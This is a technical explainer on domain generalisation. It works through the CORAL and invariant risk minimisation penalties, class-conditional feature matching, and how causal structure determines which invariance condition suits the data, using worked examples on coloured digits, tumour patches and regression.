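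Constant factors differ between papers, which makes published values of $\lambda$ hard to compare. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) penalises only covariance differences. It counts each pair of environments twice, includes each environment's comparison with itself, and divides the sum by $E^2$. For two environments, the result is half the covariance term above, while the Deep CORAL loss is $1/(4d^2)$ times that term.

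The number of pairs can also become too large. The WILDS camera-trap task has 243 training cameras and therefore 29,403 pairs, which is one reason to sample a few environments at a time. For recordings of brain activity, *A Sliced-Wasserstein Framework on Correlation Matrices for EEG Decoding* (2026) instead aligns every environment with one common reference distribution, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of environments.

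The choice of layer can also affect accuracy. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) compared matching at the last layer with matching at all three layers of a small network, using digits with added noise. Matching at all layers raised accuracy from 65.2% to 77.9% when the layers narrowed towards the output, but only from 67.2% to 70.4% when they all had the same width. A single-layer network with CORAL reached 69.1%, which was better than both three-layer networks with last-layer matching but worse than both with matching at all layers.

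### The penalty on the coloured digits

The coloured-digits example is small enough that we can compute the penalty exactly. Let the digit feature be +1 for a high digit and −1 for a low one, and the colour feature be +1 for red and −1 for green. The two labels are equally common, so each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both training environments.

The covariance between the two features does change. Digit and label agree 75% of the time, so the average of their product is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. For colour and label, it is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ in the first environment and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ in the second. Digit and colour are linked only through the label, so their covariance is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ in the first environment and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ in the second:

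$$C_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The covariance matrices differ by 0.1 in two entries, so the squared Frobenius norm of their difference is 0.02. With $d = 2$, the Deep CORAL penalty is $0.02/16 = 0.00125$. The table compares this with the penalty on each feature alone, and also gives the lowest cross-entropy loss a classifier can reach with those features on the pooled training data.

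| Features in the representation | Deep CORAL penalty | Lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0 | 0.56 |
| Colour | 0 | 0.42 |
| Digit and colour | 0.00125 | 0.35 |

The CORAL penalty does not detect this shortcut, because red and green are equally common in both environments and the penalty does not measure the link between colour and label, which is all that changes. For these three representations, a penalty weight above about 55 would give colour alone a lower penalised loss than both features together, so a strong penalty could remove the reliable feature and keep the spurious one. The digit alone would not be the best choice at any weight, because colour alone has the same penalty and a lower loss.

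Unlabelled test images would not solve the problem, because the penalty on colour alone would still be zero. The covariance between digit and colour is −0.4 in the test environment, so comparing that environment with the first training environment raises the penalty on both features together to about 0.06.

Experiments with real networks agree with the calculation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that CORAL scored 10.1% and ERM 10.0% in the environment with reversed colours, with hyperparameters chosen using validation data similar to the training data. *Moment Alignment* (2025) found that both methods averaged 51.7% across the three environments.

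Small batches cause a separate problem by inflating the estimated penalty. With eight images per environment, chance alone typically makes the two estimated covariances differ by about 0.5, five times the true difference. The estimated penalty on both features would average about 0.04, more than 30 times its true value. Real networks have many more features. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048, and their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

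Napoli and White (2025), in *Variance Matters*, note that such noise can destabilise training and sometimes leave a model worse than one trained without alignment. For a batch of $k$ examples, they divide each environment's data into $k$ clusters, draw one example from each cluster and weight it by the cluster's size. This made the estimates more accurate and improved target accuracy on four domain-adaptation datasets.

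### When class proportions differ

CORAL also penalises differences that a good model should preserve. In *Camelyon17*, the tumour-detection task in WILDS, half of the labelled tissue patches contain tumour. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled patches drawn at random from slides and used CORAL to align the two sets, although about 95% of the unlabelled patches are probably free of tumour.

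Suppose a feature is 1 for tumour and −1 otherwise, with mean 0 and variance 1 on the labelled patches but mean −0.9 and variance 0.19 on the unlabelled ones. The penalty on means and covariances is then $0.81 + 0.66 = 1.47$, even though the feature detects tumours perfectly.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general limit for classifiers with two possible labels. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be a classifier's error rates in the source and target, $Y$ the true labels and $Z$ the features. Then

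$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ at least as much as the features. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The proof has three steps:

1. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions in the two environments cannot be further apart than the features are.
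2. In each environment, the distance between the predictions and the true labels is at most the square root of the error rate.
3. Going from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions and the target labels, gives $d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$. Rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

If the tumour rate were 50% in the source domain and 5% in the target domain, perfectly matching their features would make the error rates in the two domains add up to at least 10 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that minimising source error on invariant features is "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

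A direct count gives an even larger minimum for the sum of the two error rates here. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, the classifier must predict tumour equally often in both. The true tumour rates differ by 45 percentage points, so the error rates must add up to at least 45 points.

Equal class proportions do not guarantee success either. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 in the right half, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 in the left half. Shifting both onto the interval from 0 to 1 matches them perfectly, but every point has opposite labels in the two environments. A classifier's error rates in the two environments therefore add up to 100%, although the bound is zero. If both environments have labels, the mistake shows up in the classification loss, but it can go unnoticed in unsupervised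 domain adaptation, where the target has no labels.

The bound does not apply directly to a CORAL penalty of zero, because matching means and covariances does not match whole distributions. In the tumour example, a network could give labelled patches values of 1 and −1, and unlabelled patches values of about 4.36 for tumour and −0.23 otherwise. Both sets would then have mean 0 and variance 1, and a threshold at 0 would still separate the classes perfectly. But the network would have to detect which set a patch came from and rescale the feature to match, so the feature would lack the invariance that the penalty should encourage.

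Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to transfer between three digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the theory, although the penalty in these experiments came from a second network trained to tell the environments apart, rather than from CORAL.

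Where labels are available, balancing the classes within each environment before computing the means and covariances removes the conflict. Upsampling works for this because it changes both the loss and the feature statistics, while upweighting the loss leaves the statistics unchanged. Balancing is harder for camera traps because each camera records a different mix of species and may miss some entirely. The alternative is to match features within each class.

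## Computing the invariant risk minimisation penalty

Unlike CORAL, IRM compares how the features relate to the label in each environment. In the coloured digits, a red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other, so the best colour-based classifier differs between the two environments, while the best digit-based classifier is the same in both.

### One classifier for every environment

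Arjovsky and colleagues state the principle as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The problem has two levels. The outer level minimises total risk over the representation $\Phi$ and classifier $w$. The inner level requires that, in each environment, no other classifier $\bar w$ on the same features has a lower risk than $w$. Every change to $\Phi$ changes all the inner problems, which makes an exact solution impractical for a neural network.

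With squared or cross-entropy loss, the best classifier predicts the expected label given the features. The constraint therefore holds when $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h]$ is the same in all training environments, for every feature value $h$ that they share. Some feature values can still be more common in one environment than another, which CORAL would penalise.

A bound in Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), shows why this property is useful. If the loss never exceeds $C$, the expected training loss is at most $\varepsilon$ at every feature value, and the label probabilities at a given feature value differ by at most $\delta$ between any two environments, then the expected loss in any test environment is at most $\varepsilon + C\delta$. However, $\delta$ covers the test environments too, while training can only compare the training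 environments.

### A regression with three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the principle with a small regression problem. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$, where

$$X_1 = N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

and each $N$ is a separate draw of normally distributed noise with the given mean and variance. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best least-squares coefficients in each are:

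| Inputs used | Formula | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is much less accurate in training. Its mean squared error on the pooled data is 15, compared with 0.94 for a regression on both inputs. The regression on both inputs is the ERM solution. Its coefficients are 0.0625 on $X_1$ and 0.9375 on $X_2$, so its predictions depend almost entirely on $X_2$. If a test environment fixed $X_2$ at one million, the ERM prediction would be about 937,500 whatever the value of $Y$, while the regression on $X_1$ would be unaffected.

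The example also connects IRM to causal inference. Suppose the environments include every intervention that leaves the average of $Y$ given its causes unchanged and keeps its noise within a finite range. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is then invariant across all of them if and only if it uses only the direct causes of $Y$. An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, tests subsets of the input variables to find those causes. Arjovsky points out that the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and that testing subsets of pixels makes little sense because a cow can appear anywhere in an image. The earlier method also requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, but in this regression the errors of the correct predictor have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

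### From the constraint to a penalty

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, replaces the inner problems with a penalty that a network can minimise by gradient descent. The derivation starts by giving up the hard constraint. For a function $D$ that measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$, the new loss is

$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\, D(w,\Phi,e) \Big)$$

For a linear classifier with squared loss, the best $w$ in each environment has an explicit formula:

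$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]$$

An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on the regression example with the features $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$ and the classifier $w = (1,0)$, so that $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ the representation contains. At $c = 0$ the representation contains only $X_1$, which is the desired solution, and $w$ is optimal. For any other $c$, the best classifier compensates for the scaling by dividing its second coefficient by $c$, and the distance becomes

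$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\Big)^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\Big)$$

This penalty grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0 but equals 0 at $c = 0$, so gradient descent would push $c$ away from the solution.

The alternative is to avoid the matrix inverse. A classifier minimises the squared loss exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, so the size of the violation can serve as the penalty:

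$$D_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\,w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]\Big\|^2$$

In the example this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, a smooth curve with its minimum at the right place. For $\sigma^2 = 10$, the two penalties are:

| $c$ | Distance between classifiers | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
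| 1 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

The distance levels off at 0.83 here for large $c$ according to the formula in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, although they write that it approaches zero. The practical problem is the same, since the penalty falls as the representation contains more of $X_2$.

Multiplying the features by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and the classifier's coefficients $w$ by $1/\gamma$ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies $D_{\text{lin}}$ by $\gamma^2$. A network could therefore bring the penalty close to zero without changing its predictions, much as it can with CORAL. Fixing $w$ prevents this. In principle, it doesn't limit which predictors the network can learn, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. Training then only has to find a representation for which the chosen $w$ is optimal in every environment.

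The fixed classifier can even be a single number. Arjovsky and colleagues proved this for linear predictors with convex, differentiable risks. Let $v = \Phi^\top w$ be the coefficients of the whole predictor. Some $\Phi$ and some simultaneously optimal $w$ produce $v$ if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad\text{for every environment } e$$

The left side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the coefficients in $v$ grow by the same proportion. Invariance in this linear sense therefore means that scaling the whole predictor slightly up or down would not reduce the risk in any environment. To test this, it is enough to let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself, multiply it by a dummy classifier $w = 1$, and check whether the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero.

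For the three-variable regression, the condition becomes

$$v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2 + \frac{v_2^2}{\sigma^2} = 0$$

The variance appears only in the last term, so the equation can hold for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $v_2 = 0$. That leaves $v_1 = 1$, the correct predictor, and $v_1 = 0$, which always predicts zero. The risk term is lower for the correct predictor. But the two solutions are separate points, so the problem is not convex, and the result of gradient descent can depend on where training starts.

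The last step extends the penalty beyond squared loss. For squared loss and a single output, $D_{\text{lin}}$ at $w=1$ is, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. That derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the IRMv1 objective:

$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire network, including its last layer. For classification, $\Phi$ outputs logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If there are several classes, the same $w$ multiplies every logit. Training changes only the network's parameters, and the dummy classifier $w$ stays at 1.

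A zero derivative guarantees that $w$ is optimal only if the risk is convex in $w$. The risk is convex for a linear classifier with squared or cross-entropy loss. Arjovsky warns that with a more flexible classifier, a zero gradient may mark a meaningless saddle point, and he describes designing penalties for that case as an open problem.

In the combined objective, a sum weighted by $q_k$ can replace the plain sum of risks. If the weighted sum is an average over environments, the penalties should be averaged too. Otherwise, the strength of the penalty relative to the risk at a given $\lambda$ will depend on the number of environments.

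### The penalty on the coloured digits

With two labels and cross-entropy loss, the derivative for one example is $(p-y)\,s$, where $s$ is the logit, $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1 and $y$ is the true label, 0 or 1. Consider a predictor that uses one feature and always gives the label indicated by that feature a logit of $s$, and therefore a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the feature agrees with the label in a fraction $a_e$ of the images in environment $e$, the derivative of the risk is

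$$g_e = s\,(p - a_e)$$

This is the predictor's confidence minus its accuracy, multiplied by the logit. It is positive in environments where the predictor is overconfident and negative where the predictor is underconfident.

On the pooled training data, the best predictor based only on colour has a confidence of 0.85, which corresponds to a logit of 1.735. Its accuracy is 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so the derivatives are $1.735 \times 0.05 = +0.087$ and $1.735 \times (-0.05) = -0.087$. These cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the predictor unchanged. The penalty squares them before adding them, so they do not cancel. Only a logit of zero makes both derivatives zero, because with any other logit the confidence would have to equal both 0.8 and 0.9.

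The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so a confidence of 0.75 makes both derivatives zero. The table compares these predictors with the best predictor that uses both features and with one that always gives each label a probability of 0.5.

| Predictor | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Total penalty | Summed cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0.0150 | 0.845 |
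| Digit only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Digit and colour | +0.058 | −0.058 | 0.0067 | 0.709 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |

The digit-only predictor has a lower total than the colour-only predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds $(1.125-0.845)/0.0150$, or about 18.6. ERM would choose a predictor that uses both features. This predictor has a lower loss than the colour-only one and less than half its penalty, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 62 before the digit-only predictor has the lower total.

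A network can also reduce its use of colour gradually instead of choosing among these four options. Adding a small amount of colour $\beta$ to the digit-only predictor lowers the loss roughly in proportion to $\beta$. The derivatives $g_e$ also grow in proportion to $\beta$, but the penalty squares them, so it grows with $\beta^2$. For any finite $\lambda$, a small enough $\beta$ therefore lowers the loss by more than it raises the weighted penalty, so the best predictor still uses colour a little. It stops using colour completely only as $\lambda \to \infty$.

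In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the coloured digits to the same two binary features and solved the problem exactly with squared loss and labels of −1 and 1. For a high digit, ERM predicts 0.89 if the image is red and −0.31 if it is green. IRM predicts 0.5 for both colours, as does the scalar version when its constraint is enforced exactly. When the colours are reversed, the loss is 0.985 for ERM, 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for always predicting zero.

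### Estimating the penalty from batches

Small batches inflate the estimated penalty, as they do for CORAL. If the derivative for single examples has mean $g$ and variance $v$, the squared average over $b$ examples has expected value $g^2 + v/b$. With 32 images per environment, the estimated penalty would average 0.039 for the colour-only predictor, whose true penalty is 0.015, and 0.014 for the digit-only predictor, whose true penalty is zero. The error grows with the square of the logits, so it would also push the network towards predictions near 0.5.

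Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by using two independent batches from each environment. Because the batches are independent, the expected product of their average derivatives is $g \times g = g^2$. Their published code gets both from a single batch:

1. For each environment, shuffle a batch and compute the loss of every example, with the logits multiplied by the dummy classifier $w = 1$.
2. Average the losses at even positions and at odd positions separately.
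3. Differentiate each average with respect to $w$, keeping the calculation in memory so that it can be differentiated again.
4. Multiply the two derivatives to get that environment's penalty.
5. Add up the penalties, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to the risks.
6. Differentiate this total with respect to the network's parameters and update them.

The formula in the paper differs slightly from the code. The formula multiplies the derivatives of paired examples and adds up the products, so its value grows with the batch size, and it is noisier than a product of two averages. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which looks for concept directions in a language model's internal features, still uses the even and odd halves for its IRM baseline.

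The unbiased estimate is still noisy. For the colour-only predictor in the first environment, with two halves of 16 images, it has a standard deviation of about 0.037 around a true value of 0.0075. Many individual estimates are therefore negative, although a squared derivative never is, so a negative value in one step does not indicate a programming error.

### The original experiments

In their first experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues extended the three-variable regression to ten causes and ten effects of the target. They created eight versions of the problem by varying whether hidden variables influenced both inputs and target, whether the inputs were mixed together so that no single input was purely a cause or an effect, and whether the noise that changed between environments was in the target or in its effects. With three training environments, IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately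 than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most variables as causes, so it avoided the effects but also missed much of the real signal.

The second experiment was Colored MNIST. The team trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy (colours reversed) |
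|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The penalty lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised accuracy on the test environment by about 50 points. ERM's training accuracy is higher than the 85% that the best general rule could reach, so the network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels.

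IRM's accuracy was still 6 points below that of the greyscale model, which received no colour information. IRM's accuracy also fell by 4 points between training and testing, which suggests that it still used colour slightly. Arjovsky and colleagues checked this by plotting how often images with a given logit had label 1 in each environment. The curves would coincide for a perfectly invariant model. The IRM curves were much closer together than those of ERM but separated at extreme logits, where there were few images. They suspected that small differences were hard to estimate, and therefore hard to remove, with so few examples.

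IRMv1 has also worked on text when the strength of the spurious correlation clearly differs between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on the fixed features of a language model, using three text datasets and three ways of creating a spurious correlation. With two training environments and the correlation reversed at test time, IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data similar to the training set, its accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's.

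### How many environments the theory requires

A predictor can be invariant in the training environments and still fail in a new one. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theorem that rules this out under certain conditions. It assumes that the data have the form

$$Y^e = Z_1^e\cdot\gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The model's only input is $X^e$, a linear mixture of the invariant variables $Z_1^e$ and the other variables $Z_2^e$. The coefficients $\gamma$ and the mixing matrix $S$ are the same in every environment. The noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean 0 and is independent of $Z_1^e$, but $Z_2^e$ may be correlated with both in any way. Some linear map $\tilde S$ must recover $Z_1^e$ from $X^e$. The theorem doesn't require normally distributed data, a causal graph or any particular kind of intervention.

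The environments must also be different enough. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation has rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent directions of the input, the theorem needs more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments. They must also be in *linear general position*: for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$q_e = \mathbb{E}\big[X^eX^{e\top}\big]\,x - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e\epsilon^e\big]$$

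must together span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Under these conditions, a predictor that satisfies the normal equations in every training environment is invariant in all environments. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the learned predictor $\Phi^\top w$ differs from the correct one, $\tilde S^\top\gamma$, and let $x$ be the difference.
2. The normal equations then reduce to $\Phi q_e = 0$ in every training environment, so $\Phi$ discards all the vectors $q_e$.
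3. A representation of rank $r$ discards only $d-r$ dimensions, but the $q_e$ span more than that. This is a contradiction, so the predictor must be the correct one.

Linear general position is a mild condition once there are enough environments, because it then fails only for a set of covariance matrices with measure zero. The required number of environments is harder to meet. For the three-variable regression, with $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, the theorem requires four environments, although the direct calculation above shows that two are enough. For the regression with 20 inputs and ten invariant dimensions, it requires 13, and the experiment had three. It always requires more than two if the representation discards even one dimension, so it does not explain the success of IRMv1 with two environments in any of the experiments above. Colored MNIST is also outside the theorem's scope because, as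 Kamath and colleagues note, randomly flipping a label does not amount to adding independent noise.

Arjovsky gives two results for nonlinear models. The first is a similar counting argument, which shows that a model with $q$ parameters and $p$ features needs more than $q/p$ environments. A network with a million parameters and 1,000 features would need more than 1,000. He calls this result mostly illustrative because he could not prove that its version of general position usually holds. The second result covers problems like the coloured digits, where the input reveals both a discrete cause of the label and a two-valued effect of it. In these problems, two environments are enough to make every invariant representation discard the effect, for almost any two strengths of the link between label and effect.

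Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that a solution of the two-level problem also has the lowest possible worst-case risk over all environments under three conditions: every representation that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere, the training data cover all values of the invariant inputs, and the representation has more dimensions than those inputs. For classification, they also assume that at least two labels remain possible at every value of the invariant inputs. The coloured digits satisfy this assumption because of the flipped labels, but the cow pictures do not, since an animal's shape determines the label. The first of the three conditions is the hardest to check, and they leave open which training environments would satisfy it in their general setting.

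These nonlinear results assume that the classifier on top of the features can be any function, or at least any continuous one. IRMv1 uses a weaker test, checking only whether rescaling the output would reduce the risk. On the coloured digits, both tests lead to the digit-only predictor. But Kamath and colleagues found that with 10% label noise instead of 25%, and slightly different colour probabilities, IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does.

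## Choosing which invariance to require

CORAL favours features that have the same distribution in every environment, while IRM favours features that have the same relationship to the label. A feature can meet either condition and violate the other. A third option is to match feature distributions across environments separately within each class. None of these conditions suits all data, and the choice between them determines whether class weights help or harm the penalty.

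### Three conditions

*Feature matching* requires the features $\Phi$ to have the same distribution in any two environments $e$ and $e'$:

$$P^e(\Phi) = P^{e'}(\Phi)$$

CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across environments, which approximates requiring the features to have the same distribution in each one. This requirement is appropriate when hospitals see the same mix of patients and differ only in how they stain their slides, because features that ignore the stain then satisfy it. It is wrong when 50% of patches contain tumour in one environment and 5% in the other, because a perfect tumour detector violates it. Zhao and colleagues proved an upper bound on the target error with three terms: the source error, the distance between the two feature distributions, and the disagreement between the best labelling rules for those features in the two environments. Feature matching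 reduces the second term but can leave the labelling rules in complete disagreement.

*Class-conditional matching* requires the same distribution within each class $y$:

$$P^e(\Phi \mid Y=y) = P^{e'}(\Phi \mid Y=y)$$

The perfect tumour detector satisfies class-conditional matching whatever the tumour rates are. But this condition is wrong when the features cause the label and their frequency changes. Suppose smoking raises the risk of a lung disease equally in two regions but is more common in one. The share of smokers among people with the disease then differs between the regions, so class-conditional matching would penalise a useful and stable feature.

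*IRM's condition* reverses the roles of label and features:

$$P^e(Y \mid \Phi) = P^{e'}(Y \mid \Phi)$$

Smoking satisfies IRM's condition, since the risk for smokers is the same in both regions. But a medical test can work equally well in two populations and still violate the condition. Say a test gives the right result for 90% of people with a disease and 90% of people without it. A positive result then means a 90% chance of having the disease if half the population has it, but only a 32% chance if 5% have it.

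Bayes' rule connects the three:

$$P^e(Y=y \mid \Phi) = \frac{P^e(\Phi \mid Y=y)\,P^e(Y=y)}{P^e(\Phi)}$$

If every environment has the same class proportions, class-conditional matching implies both feature matching and IRM's condition. If there are two classes and their proportions differ between environments, features that match within each class satisfy feature matching only if they contain no information about the label, and satisfy IRM's condition only if they determine the label completely.

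### Class-conditional matching on the coloured digits

CORAL becomes class-conditional if we compute its means and covariances separately for each label:

$$\Omega_{\text{cond}} = \sum_y \sum_{e<e'} \Big(\|\mu_{e,y}-\mu_{e',y}\|^2 + \|C_{e,y}-C_{e',y}\|_F^2\Big)$$

Applying CORAL separately to each label detects the colour shortcut in the coloured digits. Among images with label 1, the mean of the colour feature is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.8 in the second. Among images with label 0, the means are −0.6 and −0.8. Ordinary CORAL pools the two labels, so these means cancel and the difference between environments disappears.

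The variance of colour within each label is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ in the first environment and $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ in the second. Each label therefore adds $0.2^2 + 0.28^2$, or about 0.118, to the penalty. The digit feature has the same mean and variance within each label in both environments. Digit and colour are independent given the label, so their covariance adds nothing. Without constant factors, the two penalties are:

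| Features | Labels pooled | Within each label | Lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Colour | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Digit and colour | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Of these three representations, the digit alone has the lowest penalised loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.9. As with the IRM penalty, a network could still keep a little colour information at any finite $\lambda$.

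Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional methods could in principle solve this task as well as IRM, because the distribution of digits and the class proportions are the same in both environments. Suppose instead that high digits made up 50% of the first environment and 80% of the second, while the label still agreed with the digit 75% of the time. Among images with label 1, the share showing a high digit would be 75% in the first environment and 92% in the second. The class-conditional penalty would then penalise use of the digit too, although a high digit still means a 75% chance of label 1 in both environments.

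Arjovsky and colleagues state that when inputs are discrete, labels are randomly flipped, and only the input frequencies change across environments, class-conditional matching almost surely excludes every useful invariant representation.

Splitting the data by class also makes the estimates noisier. With two classes and eight images per environment in a batch, each mean and covariance matrix would be estimated from about four images. With many classes, some combinations of class and environment would be missing.

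### How the data arose decides the choice

The smoking and medical-test examples differ in the direction of cause and effect. Smoking is a cause of the disease, while the test result is an effect of it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed how this direction determines which condition a good predictor satisfies.

They start from a simple test of a model: change an irrelevant attribute of the input and see whether the prediction changes. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if the attribute had the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* if

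$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived consequences that ordinary data can reveal, provided that they include labels for the attribute.

Suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, and the film's genre should not affect the prediction. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label is a cause of the input. A counterfactually invariant predictor then has the same output distribution for every genre among films with the same rating, which is a class-conditional requirement.

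Now suppose the task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and the review's sentiment should not affect the prediction. Readers vote after reading the text, so the input is a cause of the label. If a hidden common cause, such as the type of product, links sentiment to helpfulness, the model's outputs should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall. If the link comes from how reviews entered the dataset, the class-conditional requirement applies again, provided we also assume the link is purely spurious.

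These requirements are necessary but not sufficient for passing the original test. Veitch and colleagues tested how well they work in practice by fine-tuning BERT with penalties on differences in its outputs, either overall or within each label. They measured these differences with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is not limited to means and covariances.

One experiment on Amazon clothing reviews used star ratings as a stand-in for sentiment and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. One task was to predict helpfulness, where the text affects the label. The other was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, where the product affects the text. On both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. On the tag task, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive.

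The results on MNLI were similar. Annotators wrote its sentences to fit a given label, so the label is a cause of the text. The class-conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy only slightly, while the overall penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the class-conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

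In these experiments, the penalties compared values of a labelled attribute within one environment. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extended the analysis to penalties that compare environments and need no attribute labels. They assume that an unobserved factor affects the input but not the label, and that a hidden common cause links this factor to the label. Only the distribution of that common cause changes between environments. Under these assumptions, the data must have one of three causal structures, and each implies a different condition for the part of the input that the unwanted factor does not affect:

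| Causal structure | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The label affects the input | An eye disease and the room's lighting both affect a photograph of the retina | Class-conditional matching |
| The input contains causes of the label and often its effects | Medical tests reflect both causes and effects of a disease | IRM's condition |
| The input and a hidden factor both affect the label | A review's quality and the reader's mood both affect helpfulness votes | Feature matching |

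Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong condition can increase a model's dependence on the unwanted factor. Even the right condition does not guarantee accurate predictions in a new environment. In the review example, readers of book reviews and electronics reviews may respond differently to the same text, so the best predictor for one may not be the best for the other. In the retina example, the best predictor depends on how common the disease is, but a predictor trained on the right features stays close to optimal if the disease rate changes only slightly.

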